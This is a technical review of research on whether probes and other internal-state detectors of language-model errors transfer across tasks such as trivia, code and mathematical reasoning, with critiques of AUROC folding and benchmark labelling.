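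The probe transferred from TriviaQA to Math but not from Math to TriviaQA, and Orgad and colleagues don't explain why. Its success on Math seems to conflict with the poor results of trivia detectors on GSM8K. However, those detectors used only the question, while this probe reads the answer itself, and its Math problems are easier. One is to work out how much more Colleen paid for 50 pencils than Joy paid for 30, at $4 each.

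The asymmetry may arise because the two probes learn different signals. In the table, the TriviaQA probe beats the baseline by only 0.10 on its own task, so much of what it learns may be the model's confidence in the answer token, which also helps detect errors on Math. The Math probe beats its baseline by 0.21 and may rely on features specific to arithmetic. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it wouldn't account for any transfer to Math beyond the baseline's 0.71.

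### Why a monitor can't use a reversed detector

Orgad and colleagues report max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC) for transfer. If a probe ranks answers backwards on a new task and gets 0.2, they count it as 0.8. Two answers are enough to show the problem:

| Answer | Truth | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.2 |
| B | right | 0.9 |

The detector ranks the only pair in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0, but its folded score is max(0, 1 − 0) = 1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would hold back B, the right answer, and let through A, the wrong one.

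Reversing the scores would fix this, but an operator needs labelled answers from the new task to know whether to reverse them. A few dozen are enough to detect an AUROC of 0.2, but far more are needed when the detector is close to chance. With 50 wrong and 50 right answers, the standard error of the AUROC near chance is about 0.06, too large to tell a detector at 0.45 from one at 0.55.

Orgad and colleagues were asking whether the same line in activation space separates right from wrong answers on two tasks, and folding is reasonable for that question. But a folded score can't be below 0.5, so their observation that most scores were above 0.5 means little. Folding may also exaggerate transfer when the baseline is subtracted. The baseline on Winogrande is 0.48, so unless the researchers folded it too, a probe with no signal would appear to gain at least 0.02 there.

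### "Hallucination neurons" in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, report ordinary AUROC, so their matrix shows the reversals. They used a different kind of detector, which Gao and colleagues had introduced in 2025. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network with thousands of units, called neurons. The detector measures the contribution of neuron j as

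c_j = a_j · ‖w_j‖

where a_j is the neuron's activation and w_j is the vector of weights through which it affects the rest of the model. A logistic regression then predicts errors from these contributions, with a penalty that sets nearly all of its weights to zero. The neurons that remain, fewer than 0.1% of the total, are the "hallucination neurons".

Vaddi and Vaddi trained such a detector for each of six domains in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The domains were trivia, law (finding the ruling that fits a case), finance (classifying the sentiment of a sentence), school science, moral judgement, and code. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain a detector was trained on and 0.563 on the others. Chance is 0.5, so the margin above chance fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%. Vaddi and Vaddi report a loss of about 28% of discriminative power because they measure from zero.

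The averages over the five models show how trivia and code behave:

| Domain | In-domain | Trivia detector, tested here | Code detector, tested here | Detector trained here, tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.861 | – | 0.470 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.796 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.811 | 0.617 | 0.508 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.802 | 0.604 | 0.542 | 0.523 |
| Moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.634 | 0.508 | 0.530 |
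| Code | 0.585 | 0.510 | – | – |

Detectors trained on trivia averaged 0.589 on the other five domains, the highest average of the six training domains. They recovered between 28% and 39% of the in-domain signal on law, finance, science and moral judgement.

The code results look worst, and Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that code errors involve "maximally distinct neural pathways". A simpler explanation is that the detectors hardly worked on code even when trained on it. Their in-domain AUROC was 0.585, so there was little signal to carry to other domains or for other detectors to find. Mistral 7B is the one partial exception. On code, its in-domain detector scored 0.666 and its trivia detector scored 0.481, which does look like a failure to transfer, though the test had only 103 items.

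The code task is also far from what a coding monitor would do. The models read existing code and said whether it contained a security vulnerability, rather than writing programs themselves. The 0.687 that Kadavath and colleagues got from a trivia detector is more relevant to programs that a model writes itself.

Of the 150 transfer scores in the five matrices, 42 are below 0.5. If Vaddi and Vaddi had folded their scores as Orgad and colleagues did, the cross-domain average would have been 0.60 instead of 0.563. The difference is larger in some cells. Detectors trained on code and tested on moral judgement scored 0.210 in Nemotron-Mini-4B and 0.662 in Qwen2.5-3B. Folding would raise this cell's average over all five models from 0.508, which is useless for detection, to a modest 0.63.

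Vaddi and Vaddi interpret the 0.210 as evidence that neurons that indicate errors on code indicate correct answers on moral questions. But the test included only 66 moral questions, and the detector's AUROC on code was just 0.563. Both tasks also have two possible answers. If a model said "yes" too often on one and "no" too often on the other, a detector that had only learned to flag "yes" answers as errors would show the same reversal.

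Answer format may also explain the best transfer in the matrix, which was between law and science (0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other). Vaddi and Vaddi attribute it to structured logical reasoning. But these were the only two multiple-choice tasks among the six, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Why other studies found that truth probes generalise

Several studies found much better transfer. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on statements comparing two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In Llama 2 13B and 70B, these probes classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. In *how well do truth probes generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mishajw trained about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets in Llama-2-13b-chat. Among probes in the middle and later layers, 36% recovered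 more than 80% of an in-domain probe's accuracy, and the best recovered 92.8% on average.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the results were measured. "Recovered accuracy" includes the accuracy that guessing would give. If an in-domain probe is right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, a probe that recovers 80% of this is right 72% of the time, which keeps only 22 of the 40 points above chance, or 55%. For most of the datasets in the post, success meant scoring a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question. This removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. A monitor usually has only one answer to each question and has to compare it with answers to other questions.

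A bigger difference is where the statements came from. Marks and Tegmark wrote statements that the models would very likely know to be true or false, and the models only had to read them. An error detector has to judge answers that the model produced itself, which are often wrong because the model doesn't know the right answer. A model can represent that a sentence it understands is false and still have no internal sign that its own guess about an obscure actor is wrong. So both results can be true, and the optimistic one is weak evidence about whether a monitor will transfer.

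Probes don't always transfer between sets of supplied statements either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes in Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed, with AUROC around 0.55, when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest or when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. Probes trained on the pretend-dishonesty data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. This reversal is unsurprising because true statements in that dataset break the instruction and are therefore labelled "lie".

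Marks and Tegmark also saw a reversal. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both sets shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe can pick up a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in the true statement that Beijing is in China and in the false statement that it isn't.

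The range of tasks matters as well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same neuron method as Vaddi and Vaddi, but only on question answering. In Gemma 3 4B, its trivia detector scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on search queries, while detectors trained on those tasks scored 0.969 and 0.702. The biomedical detector scored only 0.626 on trivia, so the detector with the best in-domain score transferred worst. The problem was easier in one respect, because the detectors were trained only on questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none.

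In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested probes on seven datasets, labelling the models' own answers. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but those for mathematics and biology did not transfer. The biology questions came from BioASQ, the same collection on which Cavus and colleagues' trivia detector did so well. The two studies differ in model, features and selection of questions, and any of these could explain the different results.

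Detectors don't reliably transfer between datasets, even when the subject stays the same. How the questions are built and presented seems to matter at least as much as what they are about. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tested detectors on four medical datasets. In the model BioMistral-7B, detectors trained on one version of PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, and tested on another scored 0.737 and 0.764. The same detectors scored between 0.474 and 0.539 on two sets of medical exam questions. In the LessWrong post, the 18 datasets clustered by which of three earlier papers they came from, and each paper had its own way of writing prompts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also attributes poor transfer to cues specific to a task or dataset.

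The choice of baseline explains less of the disagreement than Orgad and colleagues suggest. Marks and Tegmark had already checked whether their probes merely detected likely text. For statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", truth and likelihood are negatively correlated (−0.63 in Llama 2 70B), and probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on such data. The truth probes therefore detected something beyond plausibility. Such probes may still not be worth using, since the LessWrong post reports that many of its probes did worse than prompting the model for a calibrated judgement.

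Signals related to token probabilities seem to transfer well. *TriLens* (2026) describes a detector built from entropies, which measure how spread out the next-token probabilities would be if the model stopped at each layer. Across four benchmarks, its average AUROC was 0.907 in-domain and 0.848 after transfer, a recovered share of 86%. SAPLMA, an older detector that reads hidden states directly, fell from 0.778 to 0.678, a recovered share of 64%. TriviaQA was the weakest training set for the entropy detector, but a detector trained on it still averaged 0.826 on the other three benchmarks.

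## Detectors trained in the target domain, including code

Vaddi and Vaddi's neuron detectors hardly worked on code even when trained on it, but other detectors did better. How much better depends on the labels, the size of the test set, and whether the detector must recognise wrong programs or only hard problems.

The OpenHalDet benchmark of Li and colleagues provides in-domain scores for many tasks using the same procedure. Its four main models are Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. It splits each dataset's answers into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Each trained detector is therefore tested on new answers from the dataset it was trained on, so the scores don't measure transfer.

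The table shows the average AUROC over the four models, with the lowest and highest in brackets. SAPLMA is a probe, in this case a small neural network that reads hidden states from the last layer. SelfCheckGPT samples five more answers and measures how closely the original answer's sentences match them. Perplexity needs no training or extra samples.

| Task | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity |
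|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 0.67 (0.60–0.73) | 0.70 (0.67–0.76) |
| Mathematics (2) | 0.78 (0.75–0.83) | 0.66 (0.57–0.73) | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) |
| Code (2) | 0.67 (0.60–0.73) | 0.62 (0.53–0.68) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) |
| Summarisation (1) | 0.63 (0.57–0.67) | 0.59 (0.54–0.62) | 0.58 (0.54–0.64) |
| Tool calls (1) | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) | 0.72 (0.67–0.79) | 0.77 (0.66–0.83) |

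Because of these differences, the same transfer score means different things on different tasks. A transferred detector that scored 0.60 would recover about three quarters of SAPLMA's margin above chance on summaries, but only about a quarter on tool calls. Summaries seem to be hard for every method, since no detector in the benchmark exceeded 0.70 on them for any of the four models.

Errors on word problems look easier to detect here than in the trivia experiments. On GSM8K alone, SAPLMA scored between 0.81 and 0.83 in three models, though only 0.60 in Qwen3 14B. The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on GSM8K, which are applied before the model answers, reached an estimated 0.7. The models differ, and SAPLMA also had the advantage of reading hidden states after the model had written out its reasoning.

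On code, no method is reliably best. Asking the model to judge its own answer scored highest on two models, and two different methods based on hidden states scored highest on the others. These top scores ranged from 0.645 to 0.774. Detection doesn't obviously improve with model size, since SAPLMA scored 0.61 and 0.70 on the two code datasets with Llama 3.3 70B.

### Why the benchmark's code scores are uncertain

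Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each answer by comparing it with reference answers. They labeled code the same way as trivia, without running the programs. This method can reject a correct program that uses a different algorithm from the reference, or accept a near-copy with one wrong index. The code row therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels, which can differ from whether the programs work.

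The test sets are also small. A fifth of HumanEval is only about 33 problems. For Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues report a SAPLMA score of 0.778 on HumanEval, with a 95% interval from 0.561 to 0.944, so the detector could be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent.

They also choose the direction of each score on the test set, which has the same effect as the folding in Orgad and colleagues' matrix. Folding matters most when the test set is small. The HumanEval scores for Llama 3.2 3B imply that the test set contained 10 answers of one class and 23 of the other. With those numbers, a detector with no signal would have a folded AUROC of about 0.59 on average. SAPLMA averages 0.70 on HumanEval over the four models, so its real margin over chance is probably about half the apparent 0.20. Its average on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, is 0.63.

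### How a fluent program goes wrong

Errors in code can be hard to detect because a single token can make an otherwise good program wrong. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) gives an example from HumanEval, where the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Python counts positions from zero, so the answer for [5, 8, 7, 1] is 5 + 7 = 12. A model wrote a tidy loop with a clearly named running total, but started it at position 1 instead of 0, so the program checks only 8 and 1 and returns 1.

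Other programs fail only on unusual inputs. The reference solution to this problem treats a number as odd if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. That is correct in Python, but in C++ and Java the remainder for −3 is −1. A word-for-word translation into either language would skip negative odd numbers and still pass every test that contains only positive numbers.

Perplexity is badly suited to detecting a single wrong token because it averages over the whole program. Suppose a program has 40 tokens, and the model gave the one wrong token a probability of 0.3 and the other 39 a probability of 0.99 each. Its perplexity is 1.04. A correct program of the same length, with ten variable names at 0.7 each and the other 30 tokens at 0.99, has a perplexity of 1.10, so perplexity would rank the correct program as more likely to contain an error.

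### Which token to read

Since a program has no exact answer token, researchers usually choose between the last token of the prompt, the last token of the code, and an average over all code tokens.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared using the last token with averaging over tokens in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a correctness direction and used it to pick the correct program from four candidates for the same problem, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that call libraries such as pandas, averaging picked the correct program 71% to 77% of the time and the last token 48% to 54%. On HumanEval the last token did better, at 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for averaging. These figures are for one plain prompt, and other prompts gave different results. The only choice that helped on both benchmarks was computing the direction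 as a difference of means instead of by principal component analysis, which takes the axis along which the pairs vary most.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes probes that read the hidden states of all code tokens in order, so no single token has to be chosen. It also uses this design to find the faulty line.

### Hard problems and wrong programs

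A detector can get a high AUROC on code without distinguishing right programs from wrong ones for the same problem. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine pass, and ten for a hard problem, of which one passes. A detector gives every program for the hard problem the same high error score, and every program for the easy problem the same low one. Out of 100 pairs of a wrong and a right program, it ranks 81 correctly, ties 18 and ranks 1 incorrectly. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although its AUROC within each problem is only 0.50, the same as chance.

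Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs per problem and labeled each one by running the benchmark's tests. They then trained logistic regression probes at three points: the last prompt token, before the model writes any code; the last code token; and a separate pass in which the model reads the finished program and judges whether it is correct.

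The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest tasks, and had Python, C++ and Java versions. Every score below is averaged over these languages. "Same problem" means the AUROC compares only programs written for the same problem.

| Model and reading point | All programs | Same problem | All programs, new language | Same problem, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, last prompt token | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
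| Qwen3-Coder, last code token | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-Coder, judging pass | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.540 |
| gpt-oss, last prompt token | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss, last code token | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |
| gpt-oss, judging pass | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.704 | 0.609 |

For Qwen3-Coder, reading the finished code raised the overall score only from 0.891 to 0.895. Its probes mainly detect problems that the model tends to fail. The gpt-oss probes learned to distinguish between programs for the same problem, but they lost much of that ability when the programming language changed.

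Prompt length doesn't explain most of the signal found before the model writes any code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe at the last prompt token of Qwen3-4B, on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. Removing the linear effect of prompt length lowered the AUROC to 0.842, while length alone scored 0.657. The probe could still be recognising difficulty in some other way. The data include only the first attempt at each task, so different programs for the same problem can't be compared.

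Whether this is a weakness depends on how the detector is used. A detector that recognises hard problems can help a team decide which ones need more testing, but it can't help a system choose which of ten programs to submit for the same problem.

Comparing several samples requires no training, so no detector has to transfer from another domain, but one such method gave inconsistent results on code. Campos and colleagues tested EigenScore, which measures how spread out the hidden states of a problem's samples are, and used it to predict whether at least half of the samples would pass. For Qwen3-Coder, it scored 0.504 on LiveCodeBench and 0.658 on BigCodeBench. For gpt-oss, it scored 0.660 and 0.518, so the benchmark on which it worked depended on the model.

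### Changing the programming language or the benchmark

The same study tested transfer within code. For the language shift, Campos and colleagues trained a probe on programs in one language and tested it on programs in another, keeping the training and test problems separate. For the benchmark shift, they trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, and vice versa. The probes in this table take their input from the judging pass. "Confidence" is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct, so it requires no labelled programs.

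| Model and shift | In-domain probe | Transferred probe | Recovered share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, new language | 0.878 | 0.790 | 77% | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, to BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.656 | 83% | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-Coder, to LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.697 | 57% | 0.815 |
| gpt-oss, new language | 0.859 | 0.693 | 54% | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, to BigCodeBench | 0.649 | 0.575 | 50% | 0.648 |
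| gpt-oss, to LiveCodeBench | 0.793 | 0.690 | 65% | 0.721 |

The transferred probes keep at least half of the in-domain signal but compare poorly with confidence. Their largest lead over confidence is 0.035, for Qwen3-Coder in a new language, and it isn't statistically significant. In three of the six rows, the transferred probe is clearly worse than confidence. A probe is worth using here only if it is trained in the target domain, and on BigCodeBench even that training helps little.

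*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly filling in a partly masked text. The probes could separate passing from failing programs, but here too they had no consistent advantage over the models' confidence.

Ribeiro and colleagues found larger losses when they changed the source of the training data. Averaged over all their settings, directions trained on BigCodeBench picked the correct program on BigCodeBench 52% of the time. The rate was 35% for directions trained on MBPP+, a version of MBPP, and 22% for directions trained on tasks written by a language model, below the 25% expected from guessing. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 50%, 43% and 42%.

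They also tried to make the training data cleaner. A benchmark's reference solution and a model's failed attempt usually differ in style and structure as well as in the bug, and a direction can pick up any of these differences. So they paired correct programs with copies that had one change, such as + replaced with −, and kept the copies that failed the tests. Directions trained on these pairs from BigCodeBench tasks scored 83.3% on new pairs of the same kind. On ordinary candidate programs for BigCodeBench they scored 19.6%, compared with 56.7% for directions trained on models' real failures. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench itself raised the 19.6% to 32.9%, so part of the gap came from using the wrong layer. On HumanEval the loss was small, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

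Ribeiro and colleagues favour the interpretation that spotting a planted bug is a different task from judging an independent attempt. The directions trained on real failures may also succeed partly by detecting the style of reference solutions. Adding rewritten versions of the buggy programs, with the same fault but different variable names and structure, hardly changed the results. This is some evidence against a simple style explanation but doesn't rule it out.

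None of these code studies tested a detector trained on trivia, so Kadavath and colleagues' result on Python functions is still the most direct evidence on transfer from trivia to code.

### Predicting when the model's own review is wrong

Many coding systems ask a model to review a program, then act on the model's verdict. A detector can estimate whether that verdict is correct, which is a different problem from estimating whether the program is correct, because a verdict that rejects an incorrect program is itself correct.

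The verdicts on programs in Campos and colleagues' experiments were often wrong. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good programs accepted and the share of bad ones rejected, was between 57% and 74%. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench predicted whether a verdict was right, with AUROCs on that benchmark of 0.699 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.829 for gpt-oss. On BigCodeBench the same probes scored 0.480 and 0.478, so the probe that did better on LiveCodeBench did not transfer better.

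Campos and colleagues tried to improve this by finding the part of the model's hidden state that controls its verdict on a program. They used training to find a six-dimensional component that, when copied from the hidden state for one program into the hidden state for another, made the second verdict match the first. They then fitted a logistic regression on those six numbers alone.

For Qwen3-Coder, this probe fell only from 0.758 to 0.728 when the language changed, while a probe on the full hidden state fell from 0.761 to 0.668. Six-dimensional components chosen at random scored between 0.48 and 0.61 after the change, so the smaller drop didn't come from using fewer dimensions. But the method gave no advantage for gpt-oss, and no method transferred reliably between the two benchmarks. The method also didn't help predict whether the program itself was correct.

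### A detector trained on mathematics and tested on code

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector that gives each token of an answer an error score. They retrained a whole Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, rather than training a probe, to read answers written by other models. They trained it on mathematics solutions by GPT-4o-mini in which four other models had marked the wrong passages.

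They then tested the detector on programs for two sets of contest problems, Code-Elo and LiveCodeBench-Lite. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked which passages in these programs were wrong, and human raters rated the quality of these annotations 4.55 out of 5. Its result was 49.37 / 98.95 for the Code-Elo programs, while the LiveCodeBench-Lite programs gave 41.30 / 98.70.

The number before the slash is token-level F1, measured only on programs that contain errors:

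F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. For example, if a program has ten wrong tokens and the detector flags eight tokens, four of which are wrong, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44, or 44 on this scale. The number after the slash is the percentage of tokens in error-free programs that the detector leaves unflagged. Neither number is an AUROC or the share of programs classified correctly.

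A detector that never flags anything would get 100, so the figures near 99 are less impressive than they look. The smallest Qwen3 model, without this training, left 98.94% of tokens unflagged in correct solutions on the mathematics test Math-500, but its F1 was only 9.86. At 98.95%, a correct 200-token program would still contain about two false flags on average.

To find out whether code errors are simply hard to locate, we need the same detector with code in its training data. Min and colleagues trained one on a mixture of mathematics and code, with solutions from both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash:

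| Test set (answers by GPT-4o-mini) | Mathematics only | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 64.55 / 98.71 | 64.56 / 98.63 |
| Code-Elo | 49.37 / 98.95 | 73.61 / 95.14 |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | 41.30 / 98.70 | 70.16 / 93.55 |

When its training data included code, the detector located errors in code better than errors in mathematics. The mathematics-only version therefore scored low on code because its training didn't transfer, not because errors in code are harder to locate.

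The threshold may explain some of that failure. Both versions flag tokens that score above 0.5, and the mixed version also flags more tokens in correct programs, about 5% on Code-Elo compared with 1% for the mathematics-only version. The mathematics-only version may have ranked code tokens fairly well but scored too few of them above 0.5. Comparing the two versions at equal rates of false flags would show how much of the gap remains.

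Changing the model that wrote the answers can lower a detector's F1 as much as changing the subject. The mathematics-only detector's F1 on Math-500 fell from 64.55 to 41.42 when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions, about the same as its score on GPT-4o-mini's programs for LiveCodeBench-Lite. On Gemini's programs, where both the model and the subject changed, it fell to 22.35 on Code-Elo and 27.57 on LiveCodeBench-Lite. The mixed version reached 68.21 and 56.80 on those programs, but only 42.47 on Gemini's mathematics, even though its training data included mathematics solutions by Gemini.

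## Detecting errors in written chains of reasoning

Min and colleagues' detector identified which passages in a solution were wrong, whereas most detectors give the whole answer one score. This difference hardly matters for a two-word trivia answer, but it matters a lot when a model writes out its reasoning. A step can be wrong even when the final answer is right, and an error can ruin the solution long before the last line.

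### Wrong steps and wrong answers

Beth's four batches of 24 cookies are shared among 16 people, and a model has to work out how many each person gets. It might write that four times 24 is 92. If it carries on, it gets 92 / 16 = 5.75, and the error spreads to the answer even though the division is correct. If it checks the multiplication and changes 92 to 96, it repairs the error. If it rounds 5.75 up to 6 so that each person gets whole cookies, the answer is right despite the wrong multiplication.

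For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked mathematicians to find the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions by Qwen and Llama models. They asked only for the earliest because later steps are hard to judge, such as one that correctly divides a wrong number. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two sets include Olympiad-level problems. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but on hard problems, a detector trained on final answers may learn to count many flawed solutions as correct. Step labels are imperfect too, since the researchers had to discard about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators couldn't agree.

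*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes how errors come and go with two probabilities. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the break probability α is the chance that a step introduces an error into a valid solution, and the repair probability β is the chance that a step resolves an earlier error. If g is the probability that the solution has no unresolved error after step t, then

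g(t) = g(t−1) · (1 − α) + (1 − g(t−1)) · β

With α = 0.05 and no repairs, a ten-step solution ends without an error 60% of the time. With repairs at β = 0.2, this rises to 81%, so about half of the solutions that contain an error are repaired by the end. Without repairs, longer solutions are more likely to end with an error. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) proves that when every step's error reaches the final answer, the bound on total risk grows in proportion to the number of steps.

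### Predicting the outcome from the working

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained logistic regression probes on the hidden state at the last token of 100 solutions to MATH problems. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five sampled solutions and 0.676 for the probability of the solution's tokens. The probes for four other models scored lower, between 0.724 and 0.852.

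A probe on the first step alone still scored 0.787, while a classifier given only that step's text scored 0.590. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally but express confidence in them. But the hidden state after the first step also contains information about the question, which the text classifier did not have, so the probe may have picked up little more than the difficulty of the problem.

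Their comparison of right and wrong solutions to the same problem supports this more modest reading. In four models, error scores were 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. If the scores follow bell curves, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.69. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions per problem and the probe picked one, its choice was correct 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. As with the code probes on LiveCodeBench, much of the high overall score seems to come from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

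### Judging single steps

The trivia-trained detectors did poorly on GSM8K. Detectors should transfer more easily from one kind of reasoning to another, but the results for single steps are mixed.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) labelled each step of Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems as correct or incorrect. Ordinary probes on a step's average hidden state scored only 0.53 to 0.56, even when trained and tested on the same type of problem. Similar probes score far higher on whole solutions.

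Their own method traces how information flows through the model while it writes a step. They replaced each layer's feed-forward network with a *transcoder*, a substitute that does roughly the same computation with a small number of active features. They then drew a graph of how these features influence one another and the output, and trained a classifier on properties of the graph, such as its density. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong steps:

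| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| None (best score from the model's outputs) | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

Only one of the six transferred classifiers, the one trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean expressions, beat the best untrained score. Training on all three tasks restored nearly all of the in-domain performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, much as adding code to the training data did for Min and colleagues' mathematics detector. Because only 0.2% of the Boolean steps are wrong, even the best Boolean classifier had an average precision of about 1%. It would be hard to use, since nearly all of its alarms would be false.

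Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, got much better transfer with a larger probe. The probe is a small transformer that reads hidden states from every layer of Qwen3-8B at every token of a step. They trained it on about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B itself had labelled the steps in these solutions, using the correct answers as a reference. They then tested the probe on mathematics, planning and general-knowledge questions.

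The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing gets a score equal to the fraction of steps that are wrong. The detectors were compared with *process reward models*, which are separate language models trained to score reasoning steps from the text.

| Test set | Guessing | Best untrained score | Best process reward model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.173 | 0.257 | 0.586 | 0.558 |
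| GSM8K | 0.061 | 0.122 | 0.702 | 0.673 |
| Trip planning | 0.524 | 0.584 | 0.730 | 0.799 |
| Meeting planning | 0.588 | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.819 |
| Calendar planning | 0.486 | 0.492 | 0.745 | 0.785 |
| StrategyQA | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.390 | 0.381 |
| ScienceQA | 0.125 | 0.265 | 0.518 | 0.553 |

This is good evidence that a step detector trained on mathematics can work elsewhere. Ni and colleagues didn't train a probe on planning, so we can't compute the recovered share. Their probe differs from Zhao and colleagues' in size, amount of training data and underlying model, and any of these could explain why it transferred better.

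The probe helped less when it was used to choose between answers. Using it to pick one of five trip plans raised the share of correct plans from 8.1% to 13.1%, although at least one of the five was correct 36.2% of the time.

### Moving a probe between mathematics datasets

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a detector that predicts the final outcome can move from one mathematics dataset to another.

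In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, which here means stopping a model partway through an answer that is likely to be wrong. They trained a small neural network to predict whether the final answer would be correct, using hidden states from every token of the model's own solutions. Their system stops the model as soon as the predicted chance of a correct answer falls below a threshold. They tested Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, where both models get almost 90% right, and on OlympiadBench, where they get 16% and 43%.

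The probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench, at every rate of abstention. The gap was slightly larger when the OlympiadBench probe was tested on GSM8K. Both transferred probes beat all the baselines, but some of their lead comes from using more of the solution, since the baselines used only the question or a fixed number of early tokens.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* uses a two-stage method. The researchers trained a base probe on ProcessBench solutions, each inserted into a fixed template, and then ran it at every token of a reasoning model's own working. The scores form a curve, called a *probe trajectory*. A second classifier uses the shape of this curve, such as its trend and how often it crosses its mean, to predict whether the final answer will be wrong.

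The second classifier, when trained on six categories of MATH problems and tested on the seventh, had an average AUROC 0.063 higher than the base probe's. It did better in 38 of 49 combinations of model and category. It transferred less well between datasets. A classifier trained on MATH scored 0.187 lower on GSM8K than one trained on GSM8K, while a classifier trained on GSM8K scored only 0.033 lower on MATH than one trained on MATH. For the five Qwen and Llama models, the transferred classifier was no better than the base probe in either direction.

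The two Gemma models were an exception, with gains of 0.243 and 0.566 on GSM8K. A gain above 0.5 is possible only if the base probe ranked answers backwards, so at least the larger gain came partly from correcting that reversal.

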